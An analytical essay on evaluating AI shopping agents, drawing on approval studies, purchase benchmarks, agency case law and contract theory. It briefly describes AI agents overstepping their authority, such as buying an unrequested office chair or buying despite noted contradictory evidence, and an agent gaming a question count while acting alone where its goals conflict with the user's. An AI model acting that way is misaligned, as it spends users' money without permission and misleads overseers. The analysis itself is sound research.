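In the assistant's defence, people don't list everything they want in an instruction. A traveller who asked for a ride to the airport may not have thought about insurance. A yes to a named product at a stated price is more specific evidence of what they want than the instruction or the rule. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about it approved it, as did 88% of the people who decided on each action individually. It's hard to call a suggestion wrong when almost everyone accepts it. The people who decided on each action individually allowed 94% of the requested actions but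 only 40% of the unrequested ones, so they weren't clicking yes to everything.

The tests in *Proactive Agent* (2024) count an unrequested suggestion as correct if a user would accept it. Annotators marked whether they would accept or reject help that nobody had requested, and the researchers trained a model to imitate those judgments.

The best argument against relying on approval is in Yan's table. When asked about travel insurance, 61% of the rule-writers approved it, compared with 35% of the people who were asked to approve every action. Filling in four permission rules a few minutes earlier shouldn't change whether someone wants insurance. With about 30 people in each group, the figures for a single purchase are rough, but the rule-writers had the highest approval rate for all seven actions. At least some of their approvals must come from the way the question reached them.

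One reason to expect this is anchoring, people's tendency to agree with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). Another is timing. In an example from *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), an assistant proposes a meeting when the user has seen only the first words of an email. The proposal would be more likely to succeed after the user had read the whole message.

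Habit is another reason for doubt, at least with people who see many more prompts than Yan's participants did. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session with one ordinary prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic reviewer, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Still, the other 86% letting the dangerous command through is not good evidence that they wanted it to run.

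Yan's rule-writers also contradicted their earlier answers. In 56 cases, someone had first said the assistant should never take a certain action, then written an "ask" rule for its category. When asked, they approved the action in 24 of those cases. For the purchases, they may have sensibly reconsidered, because the earlier question gave no exact product or price, and $12 may have been less than they feared. That explanation is weaker for reading private messages, where the prompt added almost nothing to what people already knew. Seventeen of the 23 rule-writers who got that prompt approved the request.

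The simulation makes all these approvals harder to interpret. No participant had a flight to catch or paid the $12. A person pretending to travel may not care whether they get insurance, in which case their approval isn't evidence of intent.

Both sides have a point because they are judging different acts. A yes, even a careless one, gives the assistant permission to buy the insurance, but it is much weaker evidence that the insurance was worth proposing. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between drawing a user's attention to something and carrying it out. In its example, an agent that notices an upcoming trip and missing supplies may have good reason to remind the user, but that doesn't permit it to buy anything. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in situations where nobody had asked for help. Of the responses they rejected, 61% came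 too early or went too far.

On this view, the assistant may buy the insurance only if it asks first and the user says yes. We need separate evidence to judge whether it should have suggested the insurance at all. If a test counted every approval as a success, an agent could improve its score by suggesting more purchases. At a 61% approval rate, an agent that suggested five $12 extras would get credit for about three, and the user would spend about $36 they hadn't planned to.

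A tester could instead have some people list the extras they want before an agent suggests any, then compare those lists with the extras other people approve. Asking people afterwards whether they wanted what the agent did would also help. In Yan's study, participants marked each completed action on the final screen as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure", but the paper doesn't report their answers.

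### Why people chose "ask"

Yan sees the many "ask" rules as a sign that people know they want control but don't commit to decisions in advance. An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, so it is a less cautious compromise between "allow" and "never" than it seems.

The answers people gave before the simulated day make their choice look more deliberate. The 35 rule-writers each answered two questions in each of four categories, giving 140 pairs of answers.

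| Answers to the two examples in a category | Pairs | Became an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 66 | 53 |
| "Ask me first" both times | 52 | 51 |
| "Automatically" both times or "never" both times | 22 | 10 |

Indecision explains few of the 114 "ask" rules. Of these, 104 came from users who either wanted the two examples treated differently, and so could not write a fixed rule that suited both, or had said "ask me first" both times and were repeating that preference. The other 10 came from users who had given the same firm answer twice and then backed away from it.

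Spending is an example of how little users could express with the available rules. A single rule had to cover the ride, which the user had requested, and the insurance and lounge pass, which they hadn't. "Never" blocked the ride, and "allow" permitted the two unrequested purchases. A spending limit, the usual remedy, would have made things worse here because the ride was the most expensive of the three. An agent told to ask above $30 would have asked about the $35 ride and bought the insurance and lounge pass without asking.

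The rule that fits is "buy what I asked for, and check with me about anything else". But an agent following it has to decide what the request covers, which a written policy was supposed to make unnecessary. The reviewing model in Yan's experiment did this fairly well without any policy. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the eleven requested ones, including the ride. However, these were easy cases, since a lounge pass is clearly not part of a taxi booking.

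People may also be willing to delegate some purchases, such as reordering detergent, and still refuse to delegate spending as a whole. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports that 69% of the more than 2,000 US consumers surveyed would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction, and that they trusted it most with routine purchases. Only one of Yan's 35 rule-writers let the assistant spend automatically.

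*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) also makes a general argument for keeping the choice open, using the case of a robot that can let a human switch it off. As with the lamp, asking is at least as good as either fixed answer, apart from the interruption, as long as users' answers reflect what they want. The approval rates for insurance and lounge passes give some reason to doubt that they do.

Choosing "ask" looks most like indecision for private data. Both actions involving private data were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Ten people chose "never", but 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. They could not have known that no legitimate request was coming, and "never" would have been a mistake if the assistant had needed to find a hotel address in their messages. Even if all 35 people had chosen "never" for private data, the group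 would have blocked 54% of unrequested actions instead of 40%, still less than the 60% blocked by people who had to approve every action.

Yan suggests that software could help users write narrower rules by looking for patterns in their answers. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, it could offer to allow messages to that person automatically. This resembles the way Shimizu and colleagues derived policies from people's labels, but approvals are riskier to learn from than labels from an annotation task. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since a third of the software practitioners surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Such a system could go badly wrong on the insurance, concluding that travellers want it if it learned from the majority of the rule-writers' answers,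 but that they don't if it learned from the people who approved everything.

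## Tests that score the purchase instead of the decision to buy, ask or refuse

The answer keys and human labels discussed so far mainly record whether an agent should have bought, asked or refused. An agent can be right to buy and still choose a television that doesn't work with the user's games console. Other researchers score the purchase itself. Some give a simulated shopper a list of needs and check whether the agent's choice meets them, while others measure what the client got for the money.

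### Visa's shoppers and their hidden needs

Visa launched a benchmark on November 5, 2026, and in its first round sent 22 agents to shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. Visa (2026) gave each agent 15 scenarios and three attempts at each, for 990 runs in total. The shopper was also an AI agent, as Roberts (2026) explains in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*. It had a list of needs and volunteered only some of them. In one scenario, the shopper says that they have a membership with a supplier and that a relative recommended a TV brand. The agent has to ask the shopper for the rest, including the budget, the video formats the TV must support and the gaming features it needs.

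To pass, an agent must uncover every need on the list and then buy a product that meets them all, or buy nothing if no product does. Visa added the first requirement to rule out lucky guesses, so an agent that skips the questions and happens to pick a suitable television fails.

The agents passed 57.2% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder did best, passing 82.2% each (37 of 45 runs), and the worst agent passed 28.9%. The five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Some of that gap is due to the scoring, because an agent must uncover every need to pass.

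Agents passed all three attempts in only 34.2% of the combinations of model and scenario. Based on these figures, an agent that has passed one attempt at a scenario has about a 60% chance of passing the other two. A user who lets an agent buy a laptop because it once bought a good television is relying on weak evidence.

About 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase, and these made up 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper, because Visa also fails an agent that buys before it has uncovered everything. The published totals don't separate these from purchases of the wrong product. The totals also shifted slightly within a week. *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026) reports an overall pass rate of 56.6% from the company's announcement in Taiwan, which is about six fewer passes.

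Visa processes payments and sells products meant to make shopping agents trustworthy. A finding that agents are promising but unreliable suits that business, and the announcement mentions the products right after the low figures for consumer trust. But the company has put replays of the agents' attempts online, where anyone can check them.

The simulated shopper can also cause errors. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a similar benchmark, lists three mistakes that a shopper played by a language model can make: adding needs that were not in its goal, distorting the goal, and not answering a question about something essential. Any of these may cause the shopping agent to fail.

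### Needs spread over a query, a profile and answers

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) avoided this problem by scripting the shopper. The three researchers, who work for the online marketplace Shopee, built 662 tasks from real Amazon products and reviews. In each task the shopper has ten needs on average. About six are in the shopper's query, two are in a saved profile that the agent can open, and two come out only if the agent asks. A question gets the scripted answer only if it contains a trigger word, such as "rating" or "stars". In an audit, 24 of 651 well-aimed questions failed to trigger the answer they should have.

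One shopper wants a wireless charger that can hold a phone standing up or lying down. According to the profile, it should also be black. If the agent asks the right questions, it also learns that the charger needs a USB connection and an average rating of at least 3.5 stars.

Du and colleagues start from a product, turn its features into a list of needs, and then have a language model write the query. An agent answers correctly if it recommends that product or another that meets every need. A second language model checks each need separately, so the results also show where an agent found or missed each one.

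| Model | Tasks correct | Query needs met | Profile needs met | Needs revealed by asking met | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 1.4 |
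| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.0 |

Every model did better on the needs stated in the query than on the hidden ones. Almost every model opened the profile, so models missed the hidden needs mostly because they didn't use what they had read. Claude Opus 4.6 got the most tasks right, even though it gave no recommendation in 15% of tasks.

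The last two columns show that Opus averaged roughly one question for every three tasks, while GPT-5.4 asked almost four per task. Yet Opus met nearly as many of the hidden needs that an agent can learn by asking, probably because the query alone often identifies the product. In 95.5% of correct answers, the agent had found the product from which the researchers built the task, out of a catalogue of 3.7 million. An agent that finds this product from the details in the query meets the hidden needs without learning what they are. Many products would meet a need such as a 3.5-star rating anyway.

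Visa would fail those runs, while Du and colleagues pass them. Either choice is defensible. A charger that fits serves the shopper equally well whether the agent chose it by luck or by design. But a developer who wants to know how the agent will do on the next purchase should not count a lucky choice as a pass.

### What the list settles, and what it leaves out

A hidden list settles what the shopper wants, and the agent has a fair chance of finding out because the shopper will answer its questions. In PayBench's first draft, the hidden preference could be impossible to discover if the scenario held no clue to it.

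But the list is definite because somebody made it up, and it can include requirements no person cares about. The charger in *EComAgentBench* has to be compatible with an operating system called "2-COIN", a catalogue error that the researchers kept so that a program could check for it. Some of the difficulty also comes from indirect descriptions, such as the query's "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector" for a micro-USB plug. Average accuracy was 51.8% on tasks with at most one such description and 27.2% on tasks with three or more.

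A tester must also turn loose words, such as "about $40" for the lamp, into exact requirements. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), which tests agents on filling a basket within a budget, treats "around" an amount as a range with a minimum and a maximum. Only 49% of the agents' baskets fell inside that range, mostly because agents spent less than the minimum, whereas 85% met the budget when the shopper stated a maximum. Spending less isn't clearly a mistake, since a shopper who says "about $40" may be delighted with a good lamp at $28 or may suspect that it's flimsy.

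The agents are also told that there is something to find. The prompt in *EComAgentBench* lists all three sources and tells the agent to consult them. A shopping test in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) warns the agent that preferences the shopper never stated will count towards its reward. Ordinary users don't give such warnings, and Pochampally's models asked for permission less often when their prompt didn't mention that option. Scores from these tests therefore probably overstate how often agents would ask in everyday use.

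These tests also usually don't penalize questions. *ChatShop* (2024), an earlier test of this type, gives every successful session full marks if the agent stays within a fixed number of questions. Du and colleagues allow ten turns. In the lamp calculation, this amounts to setting the cost of an interruption, c, at zero up to the limit and prohibitively high after it. An agent could therefore ask ten questions about a charger and get a perfect score, even though its user would soon tire of being asked so much.

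### Preferences that form during the choice

Visa justifies its benchmark by noting that consumers often don't clearly know what they want at the outset. But its simulated shopper starts with a complete list of what it wants and withholds part of it, while real shoppers may have no such list.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence and argued that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, and that the form of the question affects the result. Some of the best evidence comes from work in which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets of similar average value, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a lower chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. If they had started with a fixed value for each bet, they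 would have ranked the bets the same way whether choosing or pricing. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they name a price and to the chance of winning when they choose.

The range of products on offer also affects which one people choose. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one split about evenly. When a second group could also choose a much more expensive camera, more than half took the mid-priced one and far fewer took the cheap one.

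Which product a user would choose also depends on what the purchase is for. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) uses the example of jam, where shoppers give more weight to quality when they think of it as a treat and to price when they think of it as a staple. Suppose a better jam costs $3 more and scores three points higher on a ten-point scale. Someone who values each point at $1.50 will buy it, but someone who values each point at 50 cents won't. The same person could value a point at either amount, depending on whether the jam is for a birthday breakfast or the children's sandwiches.

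Scoring a purchase against a hidden list of preferences is difficult because a shopping agent helps form those preferences when it decides which televisions to show, in what order, and what to ask about them. Suppose a user asks for a 55-inch television, the agent asks how far away the sofa is, and the user decides that 43 inches would be better. The agent has served the user well, but a test with "55-inch" on its list would mark the purchase wrong. A scripted shopper would still want 55 inches after the agent's question.

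The objection applies to some needs much more than others. A child's console and a fridge's model number are facts that were fixed before the user started shopping. People also tend to know what they want from things they buy every month. Preferences about brand, quality and how much to spend are more likely to form while the user is shopping. Visa's television list has both kinds of need. Roberts mentions compatibility with a child's console and Dolby Vision, a picture format that many buyers may never have thought about until a seller brought it up. Separate pass rates for the two kinds would show how much the score depends on shoppers already knowing what they want.

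*ChatShop* assumes that the shopper already knows the target product. It lists this as a limitation and notes that dropping the assumption would take real data on how shoppers' knowledge changes as they search. Testers could also use real shoppers and have them rate the product after a few weeks. But by then the agent would have influenced what the shoppers wanted, so an agent that was good at persuading people they had bought the right thing would score well.

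### What the money achieved

A tester can avoid most of this by giving the agent a job with a checkable result. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, whose dishonest sellers charged agents twice for the same data, the client asks a financial question and gives the agent a few cents to buy data, so nobody has to guess which data the client would prefer. The benchmark has 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, such as valuing two companies from price quotes and filings, and 76 research questions that use live sources. Twelve models did all of them, using small real payments.

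The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the agents used to reach the models. BlockRun may therefore benefit if more developers give their agents wallets.

The headline figure is waste per $100 spent. *Agent Money Benchmark* computes it in four steps:

- The cost of a task is what the agent paid for data plus what it cost to run the model.
- If a payment task fails, all of its cost counts as wasted. For a research question, the wasted share is the share of marks the answer missed, so an answer that scores 80 out of 100 wastes 20% of its cost.
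- For each of the two groups, the wasted share r is the total wasted cost divided by the total cost.
- Waste per $100 is 50 × r(payments) + 50 × r(research), as if the client had spent half the money on each.

For Claude Fable 5.2, r is 2.7% for payments and 39.2% for research, which gives 50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392, or about $21.0. This was the lowest of the 12, and GPT-6 Luna's $70.8 was the highest.

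| Model | Payment tasks passed | Mean research score | Cost per research question | Waste per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.8% | 73.6 | $2.21 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.5% | 68.4 | $0.29 | $24.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 68.8 | $1.43 | $32.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.8% | 52.3 | $1.53 | $33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 54.3 | $0.24 | $58.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 42.4 | $0.03 | $70.8 |

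Of the $50 that Fable notionally spent on research, about 15 cents went to sellers for data and the rest paid for running the model. More than $19 of its $21 in waste is therefore the cost of running the model to produce imperfect answers, which is not what "bad spending" usually means.

Waste is also a percentage, so it doesn't show how much each model costs. Fable wasted 39.2% of $2.21, or about 87 cents per research question. Luna wasted about 64% of 2.6 cents, or less than 2 cents. Luna may still be the worse deal if the client acts on its answers, but the formula doesn't include losses from acting on a wrong one.

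Because expensive tasks count for more, a model also scores worse if it spends most on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the marks on the average question but 65.5% when questions are weighted by cost. This penalty seems fair, since a good buyer should notice when more spending isn't helping. The exact ranking is less reliable, because the 95% interval for Fable ($12.5 to $29.4) lies within the one for GPT-6.1 Sol ($9.4 to $35.9), and Sol comes out ahead if payments make up between about 83% and 97% of spending.

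This approach is useful because it distinguishes agents whose purchases look the same. In one case, two models paid $0.0075 each for identical price data, so an answer key for the purchase alone would have scored them the same. But GLM 5.3 used the data to write an answer that scored 87 out of 100, while GPT-6 Luna scored zero because the prices it reported failed a required check.

Even so, the benchmark judges payments by the agent's behavior as well as the result. In one task, a seller asked for a second payment for a filing sheet. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the sheet from another seller for a cent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the first seller another tenth of a cent. Both stayed within the budget, but Sonnet failed for paying twice, although it had spent $0.009 less. The rule against paying twice makes sense, because a buyer that does so will eventually lose much more than a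 tenth of a cent. But it governs behavior, much like the rules in a user's policy, and in this case breaking it would have left the client better off.

### Vague instructions and the price of coffee

A result can also be a poor measure because the user never asked for it. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes a study by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Eight models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. The researchers recorded how often the models picked the product with the lowest price per unit of weight. They varied whether the goal clearly specified the lowest price per weight or was vaguer, and whether each request was free or had a simulated $10 charge.

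| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

The vague goal lowered the success rate by only 5 points when information was free, but by 54 when there was a charge for it. Models given both the vague goal and the charge often didn't look up the package's weight, which is needed to work out a unit price. They also often skipped the cents, which the test kept in a separate field. That separation is artificial, but models could still leave out the weight when the researchers put the whole price in one field.

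The 29% is not clear evidence that the models did anything wrong. If it cost $10 to check the weight of a bag of coffee, most people would want the agent to skip the check, since the saving would rarely come to $10. The models that stopped looking might well have scored higher if the charge had been subtracted from the saving. The 83% is more informative because it shows that the same models usually paid for the facts when the goal made clear that those facts mattered.

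The charge is less far-fetched than it seems, because every page an agent reads takes time and computing. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, running the models accounted for 58% to 99.9% of research spending. A user who cares about unit prices would do well to say so, particularly to an agent whose developer is trying to keep costs down.

### A good purchase that nobody authorised

In the earlier example, a user says, "See what a decent office chair would cost." An agent asks about the user's back, height and budget, finds an excellent chair at a fair price and orders it. The agent has identified and met all the user's needs and spent the money well, but the user had asked only for a price.

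The tests in this section are poorly suited to judging whether an agent should buy, ask or refuse, because they begin after the user has decided to buy. Visa counts buying nothing as correct only if no product fits. *EComAgentBench* requires every agent to finish by recommending exactly one product. In Shimizu and colleagues' terms, both measure fit and assume permission. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, the client has already ordered the work and set the budget. An agent does fail if it buys from a seller the client hasn't approved, but that and paying on expired quotes were together the main fault in only 10 of 175 failed runs.

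This is fine as long as readers treat the scores as measures of the purchase, not of the decision to buy. Training agents on the scores would cause problems, though, because an agent gets full marks for buying the chair and none for reporting the price and stopping.

A test can score both the agent's permission to buy and the purchase itself if it checks permission first. In one task from *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a user asks the agent to order a $62 set of candles and spend no more than $70. The shop's cart page shows a code for 15% off, which the user hasn't mentioned. To complete the task, the agent must place one order, stay within $70 and use the code. An agent that ignores the code stays within its authority but costs the user an extra $9.30. An agent that uses the code twice, to get a second set as a bargain, fails because it may place only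 one order.

The order of the checks matters because if a tester added points for permission to points for quality, an agent could make up for an unauthorised purchase by finding a good enough deal. If quality counts only for authorised purchases, the office chair is scored as an overreach no matter how comfortable it is.

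## How courts judge an agent who acted on an ambiguous order

A tester who checks permission before quality has to decide what the user permitted. In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts for someone else, called the principal. Courts have long had to decide what principals permitted their agents to do, usually because a principal refused to pay for something. The best-known ruling on unclear orders concerns an order for sugar.

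### Four hundred tons of sugar

In the 1860s Joseph Gibbons Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to commission agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar. He set a maximum price, including freight and insurance, and added that "50 tons more or less" did not matter if it helped the agents find a suitable ship. The agents, George Ireland and his partners, could get only about 400 tons within the price limit. They shipped that much, and Livingston refused it.

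In the House of Lords case *Ireland v Livingston*, Livingston read his letter as an order for one cargo of 450 to 550 tons of sugar. The agents thought he wanted as much as they could get at his price, up to about 500 tons, even if it came in more than one shipment. The letter allowed either reading. The official report lists the dispute under both "Principal and Agent" and "Vendor and Purchaser". The distinction matters because a seller who delivers too little has broken the contract, but an agent who can't fill an order completely may still have done what the principal asked.

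The Exchequer Chamber, an appeal court, found for Livingston. In April 1872 the House of Lords reversed and held that 400 tons properly fulfilled the order. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent honestly acts on one, the principal can't disown the act just because he meant the other. Livingston could have prevented the misunderstanding by writing a clearer letter.

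The agent's reading has to be fair, but it doesn't have to be the most likely one. If 60% of merchants had read the letter as Livingston did, the agents could still have won. A grader who used the most common reading as the answer key would have marked their shipment as an error.

Courts had applied similar reasoning before. In *Boden v French* (1851), a principal told his agent to sell at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, net cash. The agent sold at 15 shillings and sixpence with two months' credit, and the court accepted the sale because the order could fairly mean 15 shillings after allowing for interest. An agent does not have this latitude when the order is clear. In *Bertram v Godfray* (1830), an agent had agreed to sell stock once the price was 85 or over, and the court held that he had to sell at 85 rather than wait for a higher price.

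Ceylon's Supreme Court extended the principle in *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921). Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, wanted a seller's firm, Alim, to renew an expired offer of 150 tons of coconut oil, and cabled his agent, Gordon Bonas: "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." Weiss planned to look for a buyer in London once he had the new offer. Bonas assumed he should also accept the offer, and bought the oil.

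Chief Justice Bertram conceded that the cable literally contained no instruction to buy. But cables are short and readers have to fill in the rest, and he found Bonas's reading reasonable, so the seller could hold Weiss to the purchase. The court also found Weiss bound because he had presented Bonas as his representative and because he later took delivery of 48 tons of the oil, which it treated as ratification, meaning approval after the fact.

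This comes close to excusing the AI agent that ordered an office chair when the user had only asked what one would cost. But Bonas had been pressing the seller for weeks to find the oil, and Weiss had tried to buy the same quantity earlier that month. A user who asks about chairs for the first time has given an AI agent much less reason to think it should buy one.

### When the agent should have asked

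Bonas was so puzzled by the cable that he forwarded it to the seller and asked what it meant, but he didn't ask Weiss before buying. A later court might have held that against him, because England's Court of Appeal limited the rule in 1983. In *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank*, Lord Justice Robert Goff said that if the ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", the agent may have to get the principal to clarify it before acting, "if time permits". He mentioned modern communications as a reason to expect this.

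A letter to Mauritius took weeks, so Ireland and his partners could hardly have checked with Livingston while holding the sugar at the same price. An AI agent can usually message its user in seconds, so Goff's limit applies to far more of its purchases, though only where the agent can see the ambiguity. In the ZOZO study, models often recorded that the evidence about a product was missing or contradictory and then bought it anyway, which would be hard to defend as an innocent misreading.

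Two cases about letters of credit show how much asking can matter. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents, such as proof of shipment. In *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank*, a bank wanted to pay a seller of cloves early and collect the money later from the bank that had issued the letter. It told the issuing bank of its plan and paid only after the issuing bank replied without objecting. The court ordered the issuing bank to pay because of what it had led the other bank to believe, so Goff's remark about asking did not decide the case.

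In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris* (2001), the letter of credit promised payment 180 days "from the date of negotiation by deferred payment", which mixes two kinds of credit. Under a negotiation credit, Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) could pay the seller at once and claim the money from Credit Agricole at the end of the period, but under a deferred payment credit it had no such claim. BNP paid $1,333,466.64 on the day it confirmed the credit. About two months later, Credit Agricole came to suspect fraud by the seller and its customer, and refused to reimburse BNP.

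BNP argued that it had acted on a reasonable reading, but the Singapore Court of Appeal made it bear its own loss. The court thought BNP had probably known that this was a deferred payment credit. Even if it hadn't, the judges wrote, the ambiguity was so obvious that any reasonable banker would have asked about it.

Goff's limit and the expected-value rule both favor asking, since a quick question is a minor burden compared with a loss of $1.3 million. But the limit developed among merchants and banks, who exchange a few messages about large sums, so it gives little guidance on how often an AI agent may interrupt someone making a small purchase.

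### What the agent reasonably believed

US law puts more weight on what the agent understood. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises that law. It is not binding, but American courts often follow it. Under section 2.02, agents may do what the principal's words and conduct direct or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. The test is how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when deciding how to act.

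If the agent knows what the principal means, courts apply that meaning, even if the words could mean something else. Otherwise, they apply the meaning a reasonable person in the agent's position would give the words, considering the context and the agent's duty to the principal. So an agent who knows that a $100 limit exists to let the user review large purchases can't buy the $180 speakers as two $90 orders.

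The context includes facts that the agent has reason to know. This could make the test demanding for an AI agent with access to a user's email and order history. If the office manager wrote last month that the company had changed coffee suppliers, "the usual supplier" is no longer ambiguous to an agent that has read the message. Whether the agent should have searched for the message is harder to judge and probably depends on the size of the order.

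Under the test, courts also judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time the agent made it. If an AI agent buys a lamp that the shop has described as returnable and the shop later refuses the return, the refusal doesn't make the decision to buy unreasonable.

### Why an order always leaves gaps

Livingston could have written a better letter, but no letter would have covered everything. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do in every possible situation, and they generally agree that nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

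Several of these reasons for leaving gaps also apply to a spending policy. The user can't think of every situation, and writing rules for rare ones takes more time than it saves. Some conditions are hard to verify, such as whether a jacket is "good quality". Sometimes it also makes sense to leave a gap on purpose and fill it when more information is available, as a user does by writing "ask me first".

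Professional drafting reduces ambiguity but doesn't remove it. The banking rules behind the Singapore case required every letter of credit to state clearly which kind it was, but the disputed letter mentioned two kinds. The journal note *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits* says the same rules require "complete and precise" instructions, and discusses another dispute in which a bank's instructions didn't meet that standard. A shopper typing a spending policy on a phone is unlikely to be more precise than a bank.

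Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them in. Their example is a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because everyone understands that breaking things has consequences. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Similarly, a policy that allows office supplies under $100 from approved sellers also allows a heater that its maker has recalled as a fire risk, though a human buyer wouldn't need a rule against buying it.

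Giving the AI agent a list of common-sense rules wouldn't fully solve this. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, unless the vase is sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn how people work out such unwritten terms in each setting. They think building in one community's values is no more feasible than writing a complete contract.

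They also draw a warning from research on incentives. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Compliance with spending limits and seller lists is also easy to measure, but training an AI agent mostly on that could make it worse at noticing what the user didn't write down.

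When the policy doesn't cover a case, an "ask" rule gives the user the right to decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an economic model that separates the right to decide from the ability to use it well. A user who has to approve the coffee order without being told about the second supplier has that right but can't use it well.

### Rules written beforehand and standards applied afterwards

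A policy can state its limits precisely or leave them to later judgment. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers set the limit in advance, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. Similarly, "ask before spending more than $50" is a rule, and "ask before large purchases" is a standard. The requirement that an agent's reading of an order be reasonable is also a standard.

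Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work each time someone has to interpret or apply them. Kaplow concludes that rules are the better choice for situations that come up often and resemble each other. A household would therefore write exact rules for its monthly coffee order and a looser standard for things like furniture, which it buys once in ten years.

Kaplow's analysis shows that much of the rigidity people complain about in rules comes from their simplicity. A rule can take account of returns, sellers and product types as well as price if someone works out the details in advance. For example, a rule requiring the agent to ask before buying any final-sale item over $20 would have caught the final-sale lamp that a $50 threshold missed. Each addition takes effort, though, and even a detailed rule won't anticipate events like the hurricane.

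### Scoring an AI agent as a court would

A tester could apply the courts' standard instead of a fixed answer key. The judge would see the request, the policy and everything else the AI agent had seen before it paid. The judge would decide whether the order had more than one fair reading, whether the agent's action fitted one of them, and whether the agent could have noticed the ambiguity and asked in time.

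The biggest change is that more than one action could be correct. PayBench already lists several acceptable products for some scenarios, but its answer key still has a single expected action. The order for coffee from "the usual supplier" shows the difference. The middle column follows Plunkett's rule that unclear, high-stakes choices go to the user.

| Coffee order with two plausible suppliers | Plunkett's rule | Judge using the courts' standard |
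|---|---|---|
| $15 | Gives no answer | Probably accepts either supplier |
| $4,000, user answers within minutes | Ask | Expects a question |
| $4,000, user on a flight, offer ends in an hour | Ask | May accept either supplier |

A test that applies this standard would have to specify whether the user is available, how long a reply takes and what happens in the meantime, because of Goff's condition that the agent must have time to ask a question.

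An agent wouldn't show good judgment just by asking many questions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might be a sign that its goals match the user's, but they warn that a system could exploit a simple count of its questions. It could ask about choices where the answer makes little difference and act alone where its goals conflict with the user's. A shopping agent that asked about the colour of a $6 notebook and then renewed a $600 subscription without asking would appear to consult its user, but a judge would notice that it had asked only about the notebook.

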